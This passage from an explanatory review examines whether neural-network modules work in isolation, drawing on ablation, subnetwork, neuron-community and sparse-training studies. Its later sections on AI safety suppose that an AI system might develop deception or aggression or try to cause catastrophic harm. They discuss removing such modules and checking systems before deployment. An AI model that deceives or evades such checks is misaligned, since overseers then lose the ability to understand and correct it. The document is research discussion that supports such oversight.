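The subnetworks also varied widely in size. In one ResNet50, the subnetwork for "inside" had fewer than 1% of the weights that the search could delete. In another ResNet50, the one for "in contact" had about 42%. A subnetwork that large can still be separable, but it is not easy to study in isolation.

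### Can a search create the module it finds?

A network with random weights contains so many possible subnetworks that some may do useful things by accident. To check this, Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and again found subnetworks that detected "inside" much better than "in contact", or the reverse. A subnetwork that works alone is therefore not evidence that the original network used it.

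The removal test gave different results for untrained networks. Deleting the subnetwork from an untrained ResNet50 left it at chance on both sets of problems. In an untrained BERT-Small, the remaining weights often did better on the condition that the removal should have impaired. This difference supports the view that the trained networks' results reflect learning. But the control is not very demanding, because an untrained network has no working detector for the other condition that could survive the removal. A harder control would be a trained network known to solve the task without separate parts.

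Deleting weights can also make a mixed unit respond to only one feature. Suppose a hidden unit adds a red input and a circle input. It outputs 2 for a red circle, 1 for a red square or a blue circle, and 0 for a blue square, so later layers can't use it to tell colour from shape. A mask that deletes the weight from the circle input turns the unit into a perfect red detector, and the inverted mask turns it into a perfect circle detector. The weights pass both tests, although no hidden unit in the intact network responds only to colour. So a result about weights doesn't necessarily apply to response-defined modules, which are groups of units.

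The choice of settings may also have favoured a positive result. For each trained network and condition, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings. Among those with at least 90% accuracy on the subnetwork's own task, they chose the one that gave the largest difference in the removal test. Choosing on separate validation data guards against lucky picks, but the results still describe the most modular subnetwork they could find. For the untrained networks, they reused the same settings instead of searching again.

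One setting was the layer where deletion began, and for 16 of the 18 pairings of a ResNet50 and a condition, the chosen value left the early layers whole. In half of the 18 pairings, the search could not delete about 30% of the network's weights. It also never deleted biases, so a unit with no incoming weights could still send a constant signal. These subnetworks are better described as late parts of a network that work with intact early layers. That can still be a form of strict modularity, with the early layers' outputs as the declared inputs, but here the search picked the inputs that gave the best score instead of using inputs fixed beforehand.

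### Reuse and new combinations

If networks build solutions from reusable parts, they should reuse an old part when a new task needs it. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Only the first layer has to change between tasks, because it can undo the shuffling and pass familiar signals to the later layers. To make reuse easy, the researchers reset the first layer for every task and froze the weights in later layers that earlier tasks had used.

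The networks still made little use of the old weights until they ran out of free ones. They shared many more weights in later layers when the search started with an 88% chance of keeping each old weight and a 27% chance of keeping each unused one. This suggests that reusable parts were available but that ordinary training did little to encourage their use. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is routing. An ordinary network has to use weights to carry data to a shared part, and those weights also change the data, so data from two sources rarely arrives in the same form.

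Csordás and colleagues also tested combinations directly with SCAN, a dataset in which networks must translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves such as "JUMP JUMP". Networks are known to do badly on SCAN when the test combines familiar words in new ways. This may be because they never see in training that "jump" behaves like "walk". To rule this out as the whole explanation, the researchers first trained networks on all kinds of commands. They then searched for the weights needed for a restricted set, which included "jump" alone and other verbs in combinations, but no combinations with "jump".

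The surviving subnetwork did much worse on the combinations with "jump", which the full network could handle. If the full network had applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the subnetwork should have kept that rule, because the restricted set still requires it. In a recurrent network, the search had deleted almost half of the output-layer weights for the move JUMP. Similarly, on a mathematics dataset, subnetworks found by training masks on easy problems did worse on hard problems of the same kind.

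This is good evidence that "jump twice" needs weights that neither "jump" nor "walk twice" needs. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks recognise patterns instead of applying rules. However, the extra weights could have a smaller role, such as carrying "jump" to a shared mechanism for repeating moves, and deleting them would still cause the same errors. The experiment shows that the combinations depend on specialised weights, but the networks may still have some shared parts.

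Some weights specialise in single classes of image. Csordás and colleagues took networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, found the weights needed for nine of them, and deleted the rest, except in the output layer. Accuracy fell substantially for the tenth class and only slightly for the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, for example, networks tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

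### Removing task-selective neurons from language models

Han and colleagues ran the largest removal experiment in language models, covering 46 tasks in four domains. They studied neurons in the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) of each transformer block. The MLP processes each position in a text separately, while attention, the block's other main part, moves information between positions.

One of their pairs of prompts is "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". From each pair, they calculated a score for every neuron $i$:

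$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\big)\,\nabla_i$$

where $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and $\nabla_i$ is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron gets a high score only if it responds differently to the two prompts and this difference pushes the model towards the right answer. The method therefore combines a neuron's response with its effect, whereas a response-defined module depends only on the response.

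The ablations are stronger evidence than the score, which is only an estimate. They lowered accuracy far more within a domain than outside it, most clearly for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, ablation lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on other social tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere, a difference that could have arisen by chance ($p = 0.074$).

Tasks in one domain often share vocabulary, which could explain why they use the same neurons. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the 46 tasks by neuron overlap and by the similarity of their prompts, and compared each grouping with the four domains. On an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, neuron overlap scored 0.78 and the best of four measures of text similarity scored 0.39. Shared wording therefore explains some of the neuron overlap, but doesn't seem to explain all of it.

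GPT-2-small, another control, can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This suggests that the separation depends on the model's ability to do the tasks, but GPT-2-small is also far smaller than the other six models, so the result could also be due to size.

The most important neurons for a task are fairly specific to its domain, but no natural cut-off separates these groups from the rest of the model. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points outside it. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio of the drop within the domain to the drop outside it fell from 12.9 to 2.6.

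### How the replacement values change the result

In their main ablations, Han and colleagues replaced each selected neuron's activation with its value on the alternative prompt, which calls for a different answer. They did not use zero, mean or random values. In the example with the keys, the selected neurons would carry the signal for a singular subject while the rest of the model processed a plural one. This method keeps each activation realistic, but it also inserts false information.

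They repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with mean and zero ablation. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Values from the alternative prompt | Mean values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
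| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage is greater within the domain in every row, whichever values the neurons receive. But the amount depends heavily on those values. Averaged over the four domains, the damage is 18.3 points with values from the alternative prompt, 4.5 with mean values and 5.0 with zeros.

The large figure shows that later layers use the information in these neurons, because making it false often changes the answer. The smaller figures come closer to testing necessity. They suggest that the model can solve most problems in a domain without the neurons selected for another task in that domain. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the two tasks may share only some of their neurons. The claim that domains use different neurons therefore holds under both methods, but the claim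 that a domain depends heavily on a small set of neurons is much weaker.

None of these ablations tests the neurons alone. A model has to read a problem before it can reason about it, so the neurons for physical reasoning could be specific to physics and still be useless without the rest of the model.

### Keeping a small community

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested both removal and isolation. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and did not choose the behaviours in advance. For each of about ten million prompts, they scored every MLP neuron at the last position by

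$$a = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h}\right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the model's top prediction for the next token (a word or piece of a word). They took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A standard algorithm then divided this web of links into communities of up to 128 neurons.

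To measure the effect of an intervention, Shilov and colleagues compared the model's normal probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ after the intervention, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum is over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.7 when a token's probability falls from 100% to 50%, and about 0.2 when it falls from 100% to 82%.

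A community passes on a prompt if it meets three conditions for some set of the layers that contain its neurons:

- Zero-ablating the community changes the prediction, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Zero-ablating the other MLP neurons in those layers largely preserves it, with a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Zero-ablating the community and the other neurons together changes it by at least 0.7.

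Without the last condition, any group of neurons would look sufficient on a prompt for which the layers didn't matter, because removing almost everything in those layers would be harmless.

However, in every test that removes the other neurons, Shilov and colleagues keep the 17 "always on" neurons, defined as those among the five highest-scoring in their layer for more than 20% of prompts.

The main example is a community that makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It has six neurons in six layers. Those layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons and four of the always-on ones. The results for 8,000 prompts ending in "an" were as follows.

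| MLP neurons kept in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top prediction's probability |
|---|---|---|
| All except the community | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Only the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| The community and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts, so the community is necessary for most of these predictions. Ten neurons can also nearly replace all 86,016. Few experiments have found that a module still works after such a drastic change to its context.

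In the first two rows, removing only the community did more harm, as measured by median divergence, than removing it along with nearly everything else in those layers. A plausible explanation is that some of the other neurons promote words that don't fit after "an", and the community normally outweighs them. If so, the community's contribution depends partly on the neurons it counteracts, even though it can function without them.

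### The always-on neurons

The four always-on neurons can't produce the behaviour themselves, since keeping only those gave a median divergence of 3.15. The community may still depend on them, because Shilov and colleagues report no test that keeps its six neurons and removes the always-on ones. The results establish only that all ten neurons together are sufficient in those layers.

The always-on neurons could play the same role as the shared unit in the toy network. An experimenter who kept the shared unit because it is always important, and ablated everything else except the colour pair, would wrongly conclude that the pair works alone.

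How serious this would be for a real community depends on what the always-on neurons do. They are named for how often they matter for the prediction, and their activations may still vary. If the activations are nearly constant, the community could work without these neurons if a few constants replaced them. If the activations vary with the prompt in a way the community depends on, the neurons are part of its input. Fixing the four neurons at their mean activations would distinguish these cases.

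During the test, the community can still rely on attention in every layer and on the MLP neurons in the model's other 26 layers. The test changes activations only at the last position, so the model processes all the earlier words as usual. Shilov and colleagues describe communities only as sufficient within the layers they tested. The result is good evidence that the community doesn't depend on about 86,000 neighbouring neurons, but not that it would work if removed from the model.

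### Neurons that can replace each other

Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of keeping or removing each of the six neurons to see how they work together. They used 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests, and kept the always-on neurons throughout.

| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
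| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the community's effect when the other five are removed, but removing it alone makes almost no difference. An experimenter who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting.

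Other components can back up a missing one either because they were already contributing enough before the damage or because they change their activity in response to it. When the neuron in layer 14 is missing, the other five can't respond, because they are all in earlier layers and the model computes its layers in order. Their contribution must therefore have been there before the damage. Neurons and attention in later layers could still respond, but any response is clearly not enough when the whole community is missing.

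Not every community is redundant. In a community that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Testing single neurons can therefore be accurate for one behaviour and badly misleading for another.

If two communities could each do the same job, neither would pass the necessity test, and the method would miss the behaviour they produce. Training can affect how much redundancy a network has. Lepori and colleagues trained their networks without dropout because dropout makes networks more robust to ablation, so removing communities might have had weaker effects in networks trained with it.

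### How many predictions have such a community?

The discovered communities cover grammar, common phrases, formatting, copying and some arithmetic. One community of eight neurons supports addition, and another of two neurons stops the model from overusing the word "fraction". At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3% of new prompts. This falls to 8.7% if the same community has to pass for at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for twelve layers.

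These figures count a prompt as covered if any of thousands of communities passes for any of the sets of layers tested, so some passes will be accidental. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues randomly exchanged neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9% of test prompts and the real ones 9.9%. Testing so many communities and sets of layers therefore doesn't explain most of the coverage, but shuffled communities can still achieve nearly a third of it.

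In the same experiment, Shilov and colleagues also built communities from the five most active neurons in each layer, regardless of their effect on the prediction. These communities resemble modules defined by shared responses, because their neurons are linked by being active on the same prompts. These communities covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities.

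The shuffled communities are a demanding comparison because they consist of neurons from groups that had already passed. The most active neurons in a layer are also a crude stand-in for neurons that respond to the same stimuli. Even so, grouping neurons by joint activity was a poor way to find groups that are both necessary and sufficient, and adding information about the neurons' effects made it several times better.

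For roughly nine in ten prompts, no community passed. This could be because of redundancy, because the computations involve many neurons, or because the method covers only the last position and assigns each neuron to one community at a time. The result therefore shows that some behaviours depend on small groups of neurons, but not how much of the model works this way.

### Joining isolated modules

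None of these four studies isolates two modules and then recombines them. Lepori and colleagues came close, because their networks compute a conjunction and contain a separable subnetwork for each of its two conditions, but they tested each subnetwork on its own condition. Shilov and colleagues likewise kept one community at a time.

A direct test would keep both subnetworks, remove everything else, and give the remaining network the original task. The original toy network passes this test because each unit in the two pairs still outputs 0 or 1, and the later unit still detects only red circles. In the version with a constant shared unit, removing that unit makes each of the two colour units output 2 for red and 1 for blue. The colour pair would still pass a test of only whether its outputs differ for red and blue. But the four activations now add up to 4 for both a red square (2 + 2 + 0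 + 0) and a blue circle (1 + 1 + 1 + 1), so the later unit, which subtracts 3, wrongly responds to both.

A module that works in isolation may still fail in combination if its output has changed to a range that the later unit can't use. If the joined network failed, the result would also be hard to interpret, because the weights that combine the two conditions might belong to neither subnetwork. An experimenter would need to keep the later layers fixed and report the modules' outputs as well as the final answer.

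| Study | Parts tested | Necessity | Sufficiency | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Weights for one sub-task | Strong for separate sums; also found for single image classes | Strong for separate sums | Masks found without "jump" combinations did badly on them |
| Lepori and colleagues | Weights for one condition of a conjunction | Usually found, but weaker for number | Found with biases and often early layers intact; untrained networks also pass | Intact networks compute the conjunction; no test of rejoined parts |
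| Han and colleagues | Top 0.1% of MLP neurons for a task | Specific to the domain, but the size depends on the replacement values | No test | No test |
| Shilov and colleagues | Communities of up to 128 MLP neurons | Found for whole communities, often not for single neurons | Found within chosen layers, with always-on neurons kept | No test |

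## Why use in isolation matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers usually try to explain how a network arrives at its outputs by explaining its parts. They can study a part once and reuse the finding if the part behaves the same way in every context; otherwise, the finding holds only for the contexts they tested.

### Studying a part once

Suppose a researcher finds that the colour pair in the toy network outputs 1 for red pictures and 0 for blue ones. If the pair is strictly modular, so that only its declared inputs affect it, researchers studying a later unit can replace the pair with that short description. In the version where a shared unit corrects for brightness, the description is true of every ordinary picture but fails if someone fixes the shared unit at its mean. Researchers often make changes like this when they ablate units, edit weights or train a network further,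 and they would have to recheck the description each time.

If researchers can study each part of a network alone, a network of twenty parts needs 20 analyses. If any part might change how any other behaves, they also have to study the $20 \times 19/2 = 190$ pairs. With forty parts, the number of single analyses doubles to 40, but the number of pairs roughly quadruples to 780.

These are worst cases. If each of the twenty parts depends on at most two others, at most 40 pairs need studying. But studying pairs may not be enough, because some effects appear only when several parts change together, as with the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that can replace each other.

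There is reason to expect that what a component does in a language model depends partly on context. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* points out that most research on circuits covers one behaviour at a time, although earlier studies found components that do different things on different inputs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Someone who knows what a component does when a model closes a quotation mark may therefore know little about what it does on other inputs.

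### From understood parts to an understood whole

Correctly analyzing each part of a network might still not explain the whole network. One AI safety researcher has argued that interpretability is not composable, meaning that people can understand every piece of a system, and how they wired the pieces together, without understanding the system.

The researcher's example starts with a transistor, an electronic switch that lets current flow when the voltage at its gate is high and blocks it when the voltage is low. The researcher knows how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, write machine code and a compiler for that processor, and program and train a neural network from scratch, but none of this explains what is going on inside the trained network.

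Transistors are a good example because they are almost strictly modular. Within normal operating limits, a transistor does the same thing in any circuit, so the difficulty lies in explaining what the whole arrangement does, not in parts that change with their context. The toy network has the same problem on a small scale. Its later unit computes "red and round" if it subtracts 3 and "red or round" if it subtracts 1, and studying the colour pair and the circle pair alone can't show which it computes.

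The researcher was criticizing the idea of hiring ten thousand people to interpret one small circuit each. The more pieces there are, the more of the work lies in putting them together. Checking the pieces individually doesn't make the whole safe either. For example, checking that each logic gate in a computer works correctly would do almost nothing to stop the computer from running a malicious program.

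One commenter replied that the claim is only that people can choose to combine understandable pieces into an understandable system, not that such pieces always make one. The commenter's examples were chip factories, military operations and the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. On this view, the remaining problem is more engineering than research. Another commenter doubted that anyone understands these systems well enough to give solid guarantees about them.

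Another reply was that a large system is more likely to inherit the good properties of its parts if the interfaces, the points where parts exchange signals, are clean and produce few odd interactions. The researcher accepted this as a good description of the position. It also explains why the engineering examples don't transfer easily to neural networks. The programmers of the Linux kernel agreed on interfaces so that people could work on one piece without reading the rest, whereas ordinary training rewards a network only for correct outputs, however tangled its internal connections are.

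The transistor example proves that understanding the parts doesn't guarantee understanding the whole, but understanding the parts can still help. Someone who knows that the two pairs encode colour and shape can work out the later unit's function from four weights and a bias, instead of having to explain all the weights at once. Strict modularity lets them reuse their explanation of the pairs, though they still have to explain how later units combine the pairs' outputs.

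### Would modular training make a network transparent?

Daniel Filan, who also led the research on dividing networks by their weights, wrote in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* that he hoped such research would let developers tell, before deploying a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. Tests in simulated situations can't settle this, because real situations are hard to simulate and the system may influence which ones it encounters. Developers would instead need to understand the mechanism inside the system. Since ordinary training may not produce mechanisms that people can understand, Filan suggested adding a term to the training objective that rewards transparency, ideally with little or no loss of performance.

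A critic agreed that the research was useful but doubted that it would lead to this kind of check. In the best case, where a network divides neatly into modules, the work of understanding it grows in proportion to its size. The critic expected the work to grow faster, because people may not recognise the modules even when they exist.

The critic also thought that even the best case would be too expensive, and that a network people understood might cost 100 times as much as one they didn't. Filan thought this figure was too high if it came from past work on image classifiers, because that work had presumably taught researchers what to look for. He also argued that training costs grow faster than network size, which would make understanding relatively cheaper for larger networks. From published scaling results, he estimated with some hesitation that training costs grow as the number of parameters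 to the power 1.6, which the critic found reasonable. The critic replied that the 100 was only a guess and that past work implied a far higher figure. Training an image classifier cost about $50 at the time. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years on understanding one such classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

Under these assumptions, a network with ten times as many parameters costs about 40 times as much to train but only ten times as much to understand, so the ratio of understanding cost to training cost falls by a factor of four. If the ratio starts at 50,000, a network would have to be about 70 million times larger for the two costs to be equal. This calculation assumes that researchers can study each module separately. If they had to study every pair of parts, and the number of parts grew in proportion to the number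 of parameters, the work would grow as the square of the network's size, and understanding would become more expensive relative to training as networks grew.

Part of the disagreement turned out to be about how people would build the network. The critic distinguished two plans:

- Developers build small modules that each do one thing, make sure they understand them, and then use them to build larger modules.
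- Developers train the whole network at once with a reward for modularity, and afterwards try to understand what came out.

The critic accepted that the first plan could work, much as laptop companies understand the laptops they build, but thought that building modules one at a time would greatly reduce performance. The critic had taken Filan to be proposing the second plan, and compared it to making sense of a laptop that fell from the sky before anybody had built one. A compromise would be to train a moderately capable network as a whole, study its modules, and use them in training a more capable one.

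Despite the laptop comparison, Filan didn't think any one person had to understand every component, as long as people understood the intermediate parts and how they combine. He also hoped researchers could retrain a module to better fit their description of it. The critic suspected that no complete description of a module exists. Testing whether a description still holds when the context changes would decide between these views, and strict modularity calls for the same test.

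### Removing a module

Some uses of modules don't require a full explanation of how they work. One proposal in AI safety, which its author called module pruning, is to find the modules responsible for unwanted traits such as deception or aggression and set their weights to zero. Further training would then restore useful abilities the network had lost, ideally without recreating the unwanted modules. Researchers would only have to locate a trait, not decode the specific information the network is processing. Crude monitoring of activations might be enough to locate a trait, as it sometimes is in neuroscience.

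This works only if the module is necessary for the trait, nothing else in the network can replace it, and little that the developers want to keep depends on it. These conditions are hard to meet. In the ablation experiments on language models, setting the most important neurons for a task to their mean values often left most of the ability in place, and some groups of neurons are so redundant that losing one member hardly matters.

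When someone deletes a module, the rest of the network has to keep working without it. The module itself doesn't have to work alone, because nobody plans to use it again. In the toy network, deleting the shared unit makes the later unit respond to blue circles. Deleting a module can therefore create a new fault as well as remove an old one.

The researcher who proposed module pruning called parts of the idea highly speculative and stressed that advanced AI systems may not have modules that match the traits people care about. Evidence that densely connected groups of units have separate functions was mixed, and some units respond to several unrelated things. One suggestion was to train a network to misbehave in limited ways, so that it develops a module for misbehaviour that developers can then remove. This could backfire if the training instead strengthened misbehaviour throughout the network.

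Developers can also avoid searching for the right module by deciding in advance where an ability should develop. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, assigns particular tasks to particular parts of a network during training, so that users can later remove an ability by removing its part. Developers still have to check that the ability didn't also develop elsewhere.

### Training for clusters that don't interact

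Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried the second of the critic's plans directly. They divided the units on both sides of a layer's weights into clusters and measured how much of the weight stays within them:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight between unit $i$ on one side and unit $j$ on the other. $C$ is 1 if no weight crosses a cluster boundary, and about $1/k$ if there are $k$ clusters of equal size and the weights have no structure. An ordinary network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 scored only about 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance.

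Golechha and colleagues raised the score by rewarding a high $C$ during training. They usually made four equal clusters and chose each cluster's members arbitrarily, because a more careful initial choice made no lasting difference. A small transformer that learned a form of arithmetic became completely clusterable and still solved its task. They also applied the method to image classifiers and to the existing language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma.

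They then tested each cluster by zero-ablating all the others and, separately, by zero-ablating only that one. In the image classifier, some clusters were both sufficient and necessary for recognising particular classes, such as trucks. But clusters in a network trained without the reward also specialised in classes. In Gemma, which they trained on chemistry questions, the clusters hardly specialised in types of question with or without the reward, and the version trained with the reward performed worse.

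The GPT-2 clusters did no better in isolation. With only one cluster switched on in a middle layer, the rewarded model got 80% of the test samples wrong, whichever cluster was on. For the samples that a single cluster could get right, usually only one or two of the four clusters could do so, whereas in the ordinary model three or four often could. The reward seems to have reduced redundancy without giving the clusters recognisable functions.

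The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues removed connections one at a time to find each class's circuit, the part of the image classifier which that class needs. On average, these circuits had 61.25% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Training probably didn't cause this difference just by deleting weights, since only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, less than 0.4%, could connect different clusters.

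Golechha and colleagues concluded that the modules did not bring the interpretability benefits they had expected, possibly because they had divided the network at the wrong level of detail. Another reason may be that the reward restricts only where signals travel within a layer. Every cluster can still receive information about everything, and nothing in the training gives the clusters different tasks. Béna and Goodman similarly found that limiting the connections between the halves of their two-part networks did not reliably give the halves separate functions.

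### Training with very few weights

A second approach is to remove most connections throughout the network, without deciding where the module boundaries should be. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

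They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and similarly small components) that could still do it while every other node was fixed at its mean activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating the circuits while leaving everything else intact severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

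The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

This circuit is easy to read but not isolated from the rest of the network. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. A circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested is more entangled, with 283 connections for 6 components. Gao and colleagues thought such a circuit would be hard to trace without inputs from the specific task. They also found that some but not all nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

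The nesting circuit was still good enough to predict new mistakes. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train the most capable models this way. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with added layers that translate between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in one of these sparse models and translated the change to the dense model, it had the expected effect, but this result is preliminary and limited to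 narrow tasks.

Smaller circuits also don't always have clearer units. In vision models, sparse training produced circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections than those in dense models, but they used a similar or larger fraction of the units, and the units did not become consistently more selective. Results are better for language models, where a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. But the transistor argument applies fully to single weights.

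### When a circuit works alone but works differently

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker on one of three tasks. Drori then compared what the nodes did in the isolated circuit with what they did in the complete model.

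Several nodes played different roles in the isolated circuit than in the complete model. One responded positively to male names in the complete model but negatively to female names in the isolated circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after the rest of the network was removed. An attention head that normally concentrates on a person's name spread its attention evenly over the whole text in the isolated circuit. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes picked up almost nothing except names.

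Such circuits can give the right answers in tests and fail elsewhere. In one task, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can complete these by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The complete model was right for 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that were almost always wrong on these sentences.

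The search could even find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. Drori set the task of predicting "is" after sentences about men and "when" after sentences about women, and about 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The complete model had never learned the nonsense task, so the search must have created the behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove.

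This problem is harder to detect than a module that fails alone, since these circuits work alone and would pass a test of sufficiency. They are still not strictly modular, because their nodes respond differently when the context changes. Researchers therefore have to compare a part's activations in both contexts, as well as its answers.

The findings do not directly refute Gao and colleagues, partly because Drori replaced missing activations with zeros instead of means. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that means would have been more faithful and would have required around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results also count against the search method, not sparse training itself. One reader suggested a tougher search in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the other nodes to ablate. A circuit that survives has to work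 in many contexts instead of one, which brings the test closer to the definition of strict modularity.

### When an account in context is enough

There is a good case against requiring components to work in isolation, since they only ever run inside the full network. If researchers can predict what a component does there, its behaviour when the rest of the network is set to zero may be irrelevant. For example, the colour pair that corrects for brightness distinguishes red from blue in every picture it receives, dim or bright. Its failure when the shared unit is set to 0 is hardly a defect, because that never happens in normal operation. Some of the nodes that strict tests would count as missing may also be uninteresting. Drori suspected that many important nodes outside the circuits only keep activations in their normal range, much as a constant would.

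This objection is convincing when future inputs resemble the ones that researchers tested. It also holds for monitoring, which explains an output as the model produces it, because the parts are then studied in their actual context. It is weaker for Filan's purpose, because a developer who wants to know how a system will act in unfamiliar situations can't assume that its parts will operate only in familiar contexts.

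A description can also predict a network's outputs without capturing its mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined a method that replaces parts of a model with a more readable substitute. In a small logical network with a known mechanism, the substitute could match the outputs while turning a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations. Likewise, a list of the toy network's outputs for the four pictures predicts every result when the network is intact, but it doesn't show that ablating unit 2 would stop the network from detecting red circles.

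How much independence a part needs therefore depends on what people want to do with the finding:

| Purpose | What is enough |
|---|---|
| Predicting outputs for familiar kinds of input | The module combines correctly with the others in its usual context |
| Explaining or monitoring a particular output | An account of the module in the context that produced the output |
| Removing an unwanted ability | The module is necessary for that ability and has no substitute, and the rest of the network works without it |
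| Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations | The module responds the same way in the contexts those situations could produce, and researchers know how it combines with the others |
| Moving a module to another network, or reusing its description there | The module is strictly modular over the contexts in the new network, and its outputs suit the units that receive them |
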